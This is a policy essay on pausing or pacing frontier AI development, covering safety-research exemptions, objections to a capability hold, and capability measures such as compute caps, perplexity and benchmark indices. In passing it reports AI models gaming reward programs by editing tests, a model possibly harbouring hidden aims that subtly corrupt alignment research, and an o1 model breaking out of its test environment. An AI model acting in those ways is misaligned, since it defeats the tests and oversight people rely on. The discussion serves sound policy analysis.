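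The draft by Scher and colleagues would let researchers and others keep running existing general models, so the disagreement is about whether to build stronger ones. If today's models can do most of the alignment research that AI could usefully do, holding capability at its current level would hinder that research little and give it more time. But researchers would lose help they need if only a considerably stronger model could assist with the difficult parts. Scher and colleagues point out that such a model would also be more dangerous to build.

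The exemption also lets the newest model do alignment research from its first day, when its developers have had the least time to study it. If the model had hidden aims, alignment research would be one of the worst uses for it, since a subtle flaw in a method for training honesty could pass into every later model. Amodei partly acknowledges this weakness. In a statement quoted in full on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, he calls AI an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research but says that people must use it with caution, because they may not be able to trust its work.

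Developers could reduce this risk by starting with tasks whose results people can check easily. Finding and fixing security flaws is a good example, because an engineer can confirm that a flaw exists and that the repair works. A new theory of why models deceive their users is much harder to check.

### Three tasks near the boundary

A waiting period that exempts safety research works only if somebody can distinguish it from capability research. Looking for holes in a company's network is clearly safety research, and searching for a cheaper way to pretrain a model is clearly capability research, but much ordinary work at an AI company is harder to classify and mixes the two.

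A reinforcement learning environment is a collection of tasks with a program that scores a model's attempts. If the program rewards code that passes a set of tests, a model may learn to pass by editing the tests. Anthropic's newest model could find this flaw and rewrite the scoring program so that cheating no longer earns a reward. Safety researchers would want the repair because a model rewarded for cheating may learn to cheat more widely. Capability researchers would want it just as much because the next model would have to learn to program to score well. A researcher could honestly state either aim, so a test of purpose would classify the repair by whichever one was stated. A test of effect would count it as capability work as soon as somebody trained a stronger model in the repaired environment.

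Improving a model's calibration looks safer. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and users need this in order to know when to trust it. Yet a model that knows when it is unsure will also check its work at the right moments, which helps it to finish long tasks. Better calibration can even improve perplexity, the yardstick that Altman and Brockman favour. Perplexity depends on the probability *p* that a model gives to each correct answer:

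perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

A model might answer questions with two options, always give its chosen answer a probability of 90%, and be right 70% of the time. Its average log loss would be 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303, or about 0.76, and its perplexity would be 2.15. Training it to give 70% instead would lower, and so improve, its perplexity to 1.84, but it would answer no more questions correctly. The confidence a model expresses in words can differ from the probabilities it gives to the next word, so many calibration projects would leave perplexity almost unchanged. Most of these projects could reasonably count as safety work.

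Faster evaluation code is the hardest of the three to justify. Evaluators test what a model can do, and faster code would let them run more tests for dangerous abilities before a release. But capability researchers also evaluate a model after nearly every experiment, and the same code would speed up their work. If an experiment takes ten hours and evaluation accounts for two of them, code that runs twice as fast saves an hour and lets the team do about 11% more experiments in the same time.

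A regulator could avoid arguments about motive by restricting how the results of the work are used. Developers could immediately use the new model to find the flaw in the scoring program and test existing models with the finding, but they could not train a more capable model on the repaired version until the wait ended. They could also give the faster evaluation code to the safety testers first. This rule would be hard to enforce because engineers at one company usually share code and researchers cannot unlearn an idea they have read.

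### Who decides

Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic itself decides which tasks count as safety work. It has a reason to be generous, because for two weeks its researchers can use its best model only for tasks with that label. A legal wait of 90 days would increase the temptation. A company might run thousands of such tasks a day, and it would probably have to use AI to sort them.

Amodei's proposed law would put outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access similar to an employee's, and they might see enough to challenge a doubtful claim that a task is safety work. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for admitting evaluators but says the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. METR, an independent evaluator that works with Anthropic, reported in November that the company's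 progress had nearly doubled in speed, mostly because it was using its own AI. According to Diario TI, Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. Evaluators would need the same kind of evidence to decide whether a task was safety work.

An agency could make the decision instead, but some critics trust officials no more than they trust companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could shut it down.

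The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes sorting automated AI research by risk. The authorities would decide in advance which kinds were likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources from that activity either to spreading existing AI more widely or to research that made automation safer. Repairing the scoring program might then count as low-risk if an engineer reviewed each change, but high-risk if a model rewrote thousands of environments unsupervised. Sorting by risk is better than asking whether the repair is "really" about safety, because it addresses the danger that the wait is meant to reduce. But somebody would still have to decide what qualifies as research that makes automation safer, which is a milder form of the same problem.

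### Pacing without holding

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given capability level are developed, which need not mean a capability hold. Critics of Amodei's plan say it only slows a dangerous process, and not by much.

Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's first essay, he thought Amodei wanted to slow to about 50 km/h, but after the second he revised the figure to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. A 14-day wait for each generation would give humanity 84 extra days. He says six may well be too high, and he thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

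On the same assumptions, six legal waits of 60 to 90 days would add a longer delay, of between one year and a year and a half. The effect on pace depends on how often new models appear. If a company completed a frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait could reduce its pace by about a tenth and a 90-day wait by about 43%. These are upper limits because they assume that nothing useful happens during the wait, although the company's staff and its previous model would continue capability research.

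A waiting period also does not limit the size of each improvement. A company could wait less often by making fewer, larger improvements, or it could make many small ones and argue that no single model had "significantly greater capabilities". The computer scientist Boaz Barak sees a similar difficulty. As Mowshowitz summarises his view, people might stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones, but the present path leads to a quick loss of control. A better path would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

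*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a reason against an American pause that China did not join, but not against a pause that bound everyone. Amodei has not said whether he would want a universal pause. If he would not, his case has to rest on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that developers can build it safely, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that confidence in Amodei's essay.

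Defenders of pacing can reply that slowing was always the aim. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, who manages research products at Anthropic, told CNBC, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He therefore wants a law, since a wait that applied to every American company would not change their order. It could still shrink their lead over Chinese developers, which he puts at no more than 6 to 12 months. A 90-day wait could use up a quarter to a half of that lead if the lost time were never recovered, so he also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China.

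A better reply is that regulators could hold capability under the rest of the plan by blocking training above a capability threshold until safety caught up. The agency could also keep extending the waiting period, though the previous model would still be available for capability research. Carlsmith argues for building brakes in this sense, so that people can stop if the evidence for stopping becomes stronger. The waiting period would give governments practice in inspecting research, and the thresholds would give them limits to enforce. But nobody has set the thresholds yet, and the only part of the plan with specific numbers lets general capability keep rising.

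## The case against freezing general capability

There are two different arguments against a capability hold. The first is that, although the order in which technologies arrive matters a great deal, people should speed up protective tools and leave general progress alone. The second is that a hold would slow the research it is meant to make time for, and might leave the world in a worse position when development resumed.

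### Speeding up protection instead

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means delaying harmful technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. He later applied the idea to AI in *Superintelligence*. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) developed it for governments and funders. The paper starts from climate policy, where low-emission technology shows how changing the timing of an invention can limit harm. It distinguishes technologies that increase a risk from safety, defensive and substitute technologies that reduce it. For a dangerous virus, a safety technology might be a laboratory design that stops it escaping, a defensive technology might be a vaccine, and a substitute might be a harmless virus that scientists could study instead. The strategy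 works only if people can predict what a technology will do and change when it arrives, and Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible.

Their strategy includes delaying or halting risky technologies, so a hold that exempts protective work would be a fairly pure example of it. People who prefer to speed up protection keep that part of the strategy and drop, or at least play down, the part about delaying or halting.

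Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency platform, promotes a version called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which covers defensive technology in general, not only AI. Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, understands it as favouring decentralised technologies. Her programme, written with Owen Cotton-Barratt, is limited to AI applications that could reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

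Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes three groups of such applications. The first would help people anticipate events, and includes AI forecasters with strong track records. The second would help rivals reach agreements. For example, each side in a negotiation might have an AI delegate that represented its preferences, and the delegates could try far more compromises than human negotiators have time to discuss. The third would deal with particular dangers. It includes automated alignment research, information security, and monitoring for pathogens that could cause a pandemic, all of which are usual exemptions.

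Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would develop these tools sooner by collecting training data, writing tests for developers to aim at, building software around existing models, and persuading companies and governments to set aside computing power. Much of this work becomes useful only when the underlying general model is good enough. Holding general capability could therefore delay many of the tools, which is probably the strongest reason for someone who cares mainly about protection to oppose a hold.

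A small gain in time could still matter if it changed the order of events. Suppose attackers will get an AI in month 12 that finds flaws in hospital software, and defenders will get one in month 14 that finds and repairs them. Bringing the defenders' tool forward by three months would give hospitals a one-month head start instead of leaving them exposed for two months. Forethought expects that outsiders could speed up the most profitable applications by only weeks or months, but might advance neglected ones by many months or even years.

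### Why speeding up looks easier than stopping

In its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought explains why it prefers acceleration to delay. Anyone can speed up a tool by building it, without persuading the rest of the world. It is much harder for one group to delay a technology, because someone else can still make the breakthrough, and if one investor withdraws, another can step in. Slowing a technology also creates conflict with people who are earnestly trying to build it, and often has other downsides, whereas almost everyone will support faster progress on something useful.

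The conduct of AI companies gives this argument some support. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and its best researchers to its rivals. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

However, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause that one leading company could start alone. The company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and move the staff to alignment and products. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, and it would resume training if others did not follow. Irving admits that this condition is hard to apply because the company would have to act on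 ambiguous evidence of its rivals' intentions. His proposal makes the first step easier, but a lasting hold would still need other companies to join.

Another worry is that a hold on AI alone would leave humanity facing other dangerous technologies without the help of better AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes step risk, which comes with a transition such as the creation of the first superintelligence, from state risk, which builds up while the world remains vulnerable. It estimates that AI is probably the largest step risk, so an extra year of delay might reduce total existential risk even if work on advanced nanotechnology and synthetic biology continued. A delay of hundreds of years probably would not, because the dangers from those technologies would have time to emerge.

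Forethought says slowing dangerous work should be part of the effort, but considers it less promising and less neglected than speeding up helpful tools. Someone could agree that the next researcher or the next million dollars should go to helpful tools and still support a treaty to slow dangerous work.

### Markets, obsolescence and cheap attacks

Forethought also explains how its programme could fail. If a tool is valuable, companies may already be building it, and outside money may only replace what they would have spent. Better AI may later make the same work cost almost nothing. In a Forethought podcast, Vaintrob's host doubted that cyber defence needs help from people worried about existential risk, since the industry is already large and AI companies and governments can spend billions on it. Vaintrob replied that governments and biotechnology companies clearly spend too little, though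 she was unsure how much outsiders could speed up the tools' development.

New models could make a specialised tool obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Forethought therefore recommends seeking benefits that will arrive soon, and building datasets that many models could use rather than software written for one. It also favours applications that markets neglect, and work that AI will be slow to automate because it needs people or biological experiments.

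These problems are worse when general capability rises quickly. During a hold, software that a defence team builds around today's best model might stay useful for years, because no better model would make it obsolete. The obsolescence caveat is therefore partly an argument for a hold, if today's models are good enough to support the tools.

A more basic objection, made by Scher and colleagues, is that some attacks may be so easy to carry out that defence can't keep up. Bostrom himself later suggested that some technologies might by default destroy any civilisation that invented them. One person might release a virus, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. If attacking stays easier than defending however good both sides' tools become, having the defence three months earlier won't help much. The objection is weaker against tools that deny people the means of attack, such as screening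 orders for synthetic DNA, which Forethought also wants. It is strongest where the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, because then only successful alignment research is likely to protect us, and it has to come before the superintelligence does.

### The argument that a hold defeats its purpose

Other critics think a hold would damage safety even if every country agreed to it. Different people have made different parts of this case, but together the parts run as follows:

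1. Alignment research is general work, so a hold on general capability also limits the help that AI can give to alignment researchers.
2. The best tool in any domain tends to be a general model, so exemptions for narrow systems protect inferior tools.
3. Users and developers push tools towards autonomy, so a system that begins as an adviser does not remain one.
4. Unused chips and ideas pile up during a hold, so development restarts abruptly.
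5. A hold may drive away the investment that pays for AI, so development may never restart.

The claims about research, general models and autonomy suggest that exemptions cannot make a hold work. The claims about restarting would count against a hold even if the exemptions worked perfectly. All five claims are at least partly empirical, although testing some of them would require a real hold.

### Alignment research and general models

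Alignment researchers use general models as assistants, and they may also need strong models to study. Before GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general model to experiment on, and critics of a pause point out that much of the theory from that period has had little bearing on modern systems. But under a hold that started now, researchers would still have models far stronger than GPT-3, so this argument works only if they need models that do not yet exist.

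An AI company could test how much a hold would slow alignment research by giving two similar teams the same alignment problems. One team would use the newest general model, and the other would use the previous model and the best specialised tools. If the teams made about equal progress, a hold would do little to slow the research. The company could also check whether safety methods developed on older models still work on newer ones. If they usually do, researchers have less need to study the newest models.

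A hold could increase the total danger if it slowed safety research badly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models rules for slowing AI development, including a ceiling on risk. It assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed and splits the danger evenly between state and step risk. When safety research is only a quarter as productive as the model's fitted estimate, the ceiling raises the probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. Weak research forces a longer slowdown, and a lower monthly risk can add up to a higher total over a longer period. For example, a 2% chance of catastrophe each month adds up to about 22% over a year, while a 1% chance adds up to about 38% over four years.

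The result depends on the safety technology and on how danger is measured, and some choices reverse it. It also depends on the hold beginning when existing systems are already dangerous. If the monthly danger during a hold were close to zero, as Scher and colleagues hope to ensure by stopping early, a long hold would add little risk.

The claim that general models make the best tools is easier to test. It would be false if specialised systems regularly beat general ones of similar cost in their own domains, and later sections make that comparison field by field. General models can apply what they learn in one field to another, which may be why Drexler's separate services have not become the norm. In *AI #196* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's general model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic then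 used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

Even if the premise is true, exemptions could be worthwhile. A tool for defenders only has to be good enough for the job, even if a better one could have been built without the hold. Attackers who obeyed the hold, or who could only get models from companies that did, would face the same limit on their general models.

### Why tools become agents

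Much of the case about autonomy comes from Gwern, who gives an economic reason and a technical one. The economic reason is that human approval limits how much a faster tool can achieve. If a person's checks take up half the time for each decision, even an instantaneous AI can only double the speed. As the AI gets better, removing the person becomes more attractive. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Gwern writes that by about 2007, wins came increasingly from mistakes by the opposing team's human.

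The technical reason is that systems learn better when they choose what to do next. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line from 0 to 1 where "safe" changes to "unsafe", to within a thousandth. It would need on the order of a thousand examples at random points. If it could choose each point, it would test the middle, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat, which takes about ten examples because 2¹⁰ is just over 1,000. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, first learned to predict human moves and reached professional strength. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from the results of its own choices.

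Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by taking no action beyond giving its answer. This is close to a matter of logic but, as he acknowledges, it assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The economic claim is empirical. It would be doubtful if customers kept choosing advisory versions after equally reliable autonomous ones became available at the same price, in markets where no law required human approval. A technical objection is that training to predict a large, fixed body of data may provide most of a system's intelligence, with reinforcement learning adding comparatively little.

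However, autonomy is separate from generality, as in Aguirre's test. AlphaGo chooses its own moves but plays only Go. Gwern's argument therefore weakens the case for exempting general models that "only advise" much more than the case for exempting systems with narrow training data.

People who want to stop AI use much the same premise. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training AI systems to be effective will make them more driven, whatever the engineers want. If they are right, the premise is a reason to narrow the exemptions or remove them, but not to let general capability rise.

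*LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models that only plan and predict are useful and mostly harmless by themselves, but would make the first powerful agents more dangerous because those agents could use them from the start. Since somebody will build agents anyway, developers should perhaps speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools. On this view, a hold that banned agents but exempted planning tools would slow the wrong systems.

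### An abrupt restart

One argument is that a hold that stops only large training runs could lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends. During the hold, chips would continue to get cheaper, and researchers would continue to find better algorithms in small experiments. Companies would then rush to use all these improvements at once. Without the hold, developers would have passed through many intermediate models and could have found and fixed problems in each. With it, they might go in one step to a system far beyond anything they had studied.

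The size of the step depends on what the hold covers. Suppose that it lasts five years, that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate for recent years, and that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year. A company that spent as much on its first run after the hold as on its last run before it would have about 1,300 times the effective compute:

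3⁵ × 1.4⁵ ≈ 243 × 5.4 ≈ 1,300

If the hold also stopped progress in chips and cut algorithmic gains to 20% a year, the same calculation would give a factor of about 2.5. The argument is therefore strong against a simple ban on large training runs, such as a repeatedly extended version of the six-month pause in the March 2023 open letter. It is much weaker against the treaty by Scher and colleagues, which also restricts algorithms and chips. Governments could also raise a cap in steps, as Finke assumes, leaving people enough time to study each new generation before the next appeared.

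Observers could test whether a hold would lead to a sudden jump in capability by tracking, during the hold, chip prices and the computing needed to match an older model. If both stopped falling, little potential for a jump would be building up. After the hold, observers could check whether companies returned immediately to the old trend or first needed several rounds of practice to use the extra computing well. The pauses companies have tried so far lasted only weeks, too short to test this.

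### An end to investment

In a post on the discussion forum LessWrong on 30 November 2026, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argued that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a period in which the field loses money and interest. Wolajacy reasons that anyone who believes AI capability comes mainly from scale should see only two fundamental forces behind recent progress, Moore's law (the long-run tendency of chips to improve) and growing investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. If investors lost confidence, only Moore's law would still drive progress.

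The evidence that investors scare easily is the market's reaction to a recent crisis over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which wolajacy considers minor compared with a pause. Mowshowitz reports that the market fell so far that President Trump intervened to have Huang reinstated. The fall supports the claim, but Trump's intervention suggests that governments would act to limit investors' losses.

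*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* describes a political route to the same outcome. Bans on human cloning and on editing inherited human genes may never end unless they become impossible to enforce, and a brief AI pause could become indefinite in the same way. Finke found that past treaties set no particular criteria for their own ending, which supports this worry. But AI, unlike cloning and inherited gene editing, has a large industry with paying customers that would press for a ban to end.

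Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that AI development, once stopped, is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Her argument is about a permanent end, so it doesn't rule out an AI winter of ten or twenty years. AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and both times it eventually recovered.

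A partial hold would test the claim that investment depends on ever larger models. If governments capped training and spending on data centres to run existing models stayed high, that claim would look wrong. The result could not settle wolajacy's further claim that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because that is a value judgement, and someone who expects a long AI winter could still welcome it.

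The same hold is unlikely to lead to both the most abrupt restart and the worst AI winter. A large stock of unused chips and ideas can build up only if somebody keeps paying for better chips and research during the hold. If investors leave, Moore's law might still make computing cheaper, but fewer factories would be ready to supply it and fewer researchers would be waiting to use it. A critic could fear an abrupt restart after a hold that investors expected to be short, or a winter after one that looked endless.

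## How general capability could be measured, capped and checked

General capability can't be measured directly, so a regulator who wants to hold it constant has to choose a proxy. Existing proposals use training compute, perplexity or test scores. An ideal proxy would rise whenever general capability rose, but not when a narrow project succeeded. It would also be comparable across companies and provide warning before a dangerous model existed. Each of the three proxies fails at least one of these requirements.

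### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest to cap in advance, since an authority can work out the largest possible run from the number of chips and the time available. The trouble is that a fixed cap loosens as algorithms improve. If the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years the largest legal run has

effective compute = cap × *g*ᵗ

Scher and colleagues take *g* to be about three. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be equivalent to 2.7 × 10²⁵ of today's operations after three years and 2.4 × 10²⁶ after five.

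A later estimate is higher and much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. It then estimated how much of the models' improvement came from extra computing. That required groups of models that differed in size but not in method, and there was enough data for only three generations of Meta's LLaMA, with four models in each. Within these groups, ten times the training compute added about 0.39 points on the scale. The best models had improved faster than their extra computing could explain, and the unexplained part implied that the operations needed for a given ability had fallen about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold.

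| Yearly gain from algorithms | Worth of a 10²⁴ cap after three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| None (low end) | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 50 times (high end) | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 3.1 × 10³² |

The bottom row is hard to believe because it depends on the LLaMA 3.1 models, whose result Ho and colleagues distrust but could not explain away. The two earlier generations showed gains of four and five times a year. But even at four times a year, after five years a cap of 10²⁴ would allow as much as a cap of about 10²⁷ allows today, which is the level at which Aguirre would stop everybody.

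Ho and colleagues also estimate how much progress would continue if training compute stopped growing and nothing else changed. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and better algorithms alone would have produced about 0.3 of those points, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. A hold that capped only computing might therefore stop somewhat less than half of recent progress. Ho and colleagues also found that their scale predicted fairly well the length of task a model could complete, measured by the time a person would need. By their formula, GPT-4 could manage tasks of about four minutes and GPT-5 tasks of about three hours, and a gain of 0.3 points triples the length.

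To offset a sixfold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, a regulator could keep lowering the cap, from 10²⁴ FLOP to 1.7 × 10²³ after one year and 4.6 × 10²¹ after three. The three-year limit is below the level at which monitoring begins in MIRI's draft. The hypothetical theorem prover, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would become illegal after about eight months unless its developers could use the better algorithms to train it with less compute. If the regulator's estimate of *g* were too low, the capability allowed under the cap would rise, and if it were too high, the cap would restrict small projects unnecessarily.

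The alternative is to stop the algorithms from improving, as MIRI proposes. The measure that is easiest to count depends on this ban, which is the hardest rule to check. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an early version of the draft, Scher (2025) says that checking the ban internationally looks "pretty hard" and calls it one of the plan's weak points.

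### Perplexity

The main advantage of perplexity over a FLOP count is that it reflects algorithmic improvements to a model's predictions, however few operations they use. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as the industry's common measure, about a week before the company's leaders endorsed it in their statement on keeping people in control.

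Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. OpenAI reports the average itself, called the log-perplexity. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%, and a later model scored about 0.76, or 47%.

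Pachocki associates each of these small steps with a large change in what models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing before it answered. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models became formidable in cybersecurity and mathematics, and the model at 0.76 began to resolve open mathematical problems. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could help produce an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. Progress in monitoring and alignment probably wouldn't keep up, so he wants developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they reach a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

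He has not named the score. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that the proposal sets no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal also does not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

Pachocki concedes that companies use different test texts and training data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Scores also depend on how a model cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, with the natural logarithms of their probabilities adding up to −200 in both cases. If one cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first will have a log-perplexity of 0.80 and the second 1.00. Dividing by the length in bytes instead gives both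 about 0.29 bits per byte. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this measure when he reported a score of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base. Microsoft could compare itself directly with OpenAI only because it used the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's private test text.

That text is OpenAI's internal codebase, so the published figures measure how well models predict code. Pachocki chose it because the company relies on those numbers most, and he warns that code is a poor test of older models trained on little of it. A regulator would need a mixture of texts, because with code alone a specialised programming model could look more general than it was, and a model that was excellent at chemistry or persuasion might be missed.

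Pachocki also admits that perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. Similarly, PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove a model's answers are accurate. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, either. Text is never fully predictable, so the score must level off above zero. As models approach that level, Pachocki expects smaller and smaller improvements in the score to bring larger and larger gains in ability. Evenly spaced limits would then allow ever bigger jumps in ability.

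Perplexity misses advances made after pretraining, and this is the most damaging concession for a hold. Teaching a model to reason at length greatly increases what it can do without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on thezvi that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 on their scale and GPT-5 at 2.65, a gain equal to nearly two years of frontier progress. If regulators had capped perplexity at GPT-4's level in 2023, companies could have made most of that gain legally. A change in how OpenAI's models split up text may have hidden some improvement, so pretraining could have improved more than the graph shows.

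A cap would also make perplexity a less reliable measure, because developers, who have spent years trying to lower it, would want to raise it as they neared the legal limit. They could easily do this by making the model overconfident, since poor calibration raises perplexity even when the answers stay the same, and they could undo the change after the test. Inspectors would need to recalibrate the model themselves before scoring it, and to examine the pretrained version as well as the finished product.

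Still, unlike a limit on operations, a limit on perplexity over ordinary text would need no exemption for a prover trained only on formal mathematics, because such a prover would predict ordinary English very badly.

### Benchmark indices

The third approach measures what finished models can do. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A simple average wouldn't work because hardly any model has been tested on every benchmark, and older benchmarks are too easy for new models while the newest are too hard for old ones.

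Epoch borrowed its solution from educational testing, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how steeply the expected score rises with capability near that point. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on the first and 25% on the second, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

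Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the known scores, and reports a range of uncertainty for each model. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about a model's capability. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

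An index like this captures gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which perplexity misses. But testers can calculate it only once a model exists, and the result varies with the instructions, the surrounding software and the computing power they allow for each answer. Epoch also refits the index as new results arrive, so a model's score could cross a legal limit without any change in the model.

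Another problem is that equal steps on the scale may not represent equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not add as much intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A rule that models may become "10% more capable" would therefore have no fixed meaning. A rule that no new model may outscore GPT-5 is more defensible because it needs only a ranking.

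The index could still help an authority notice that a hold was failing. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress, their method usually detected it within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration. They recommend using it to prompt further investigation, which seems right, since no government would accuse another of breaking a treaty on that evidence alone.

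### Whether abilities move together

All of these measures assume that a single quantity can stand for many abilities. Psychologists faced the same question about people a century ago, when Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats AI models as the pupils and points out that in psychology, general intelligence describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities somebody has. A model could therefore pass a hundred tests without having general intelligence in this sense, because its developer could have trained it separately for each one.

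AI models that rank highly on one benchmark tend to rank highly on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between model rankings on tests in different categories, and 0.79 on tests in the same category. Part of this correlation arises because the models were released at different times. Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a sample that covers a long period will show high correlations even if the abilities tested have little to do with each other.

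Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible, then a second sum that accounts for as much as possible of the rest, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied it to benchmarks created since 2023 and to models with at least eight scores, after estimating the missing scores from similar models. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and every test, from science questions to programming and puzzles, had a positive weight in it. The second was only just distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and completing office tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, a pattern that a colleague of the analyst recognised as that of Anthropic's Claude.

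In earlier work, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found a larger general component. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, applied the same kind of analysis to twelve tests of language, reasoning and mathematics. The first component accounted for 78.3% of the variation among 27 base models, which had only been through pretraining, and 70.8% among 26 models further trained to chat. Their tests were more alike than Epoch's and their models ranged from tiny to very large, both of which would tend to raise the figure. More recently, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 openly available models and found that the usual ways of reporting scores underestimate how strongly benchmarks are related. They also found that some test questions depend on each other, so a test may provide less independent evidence than its number of questions suggests.

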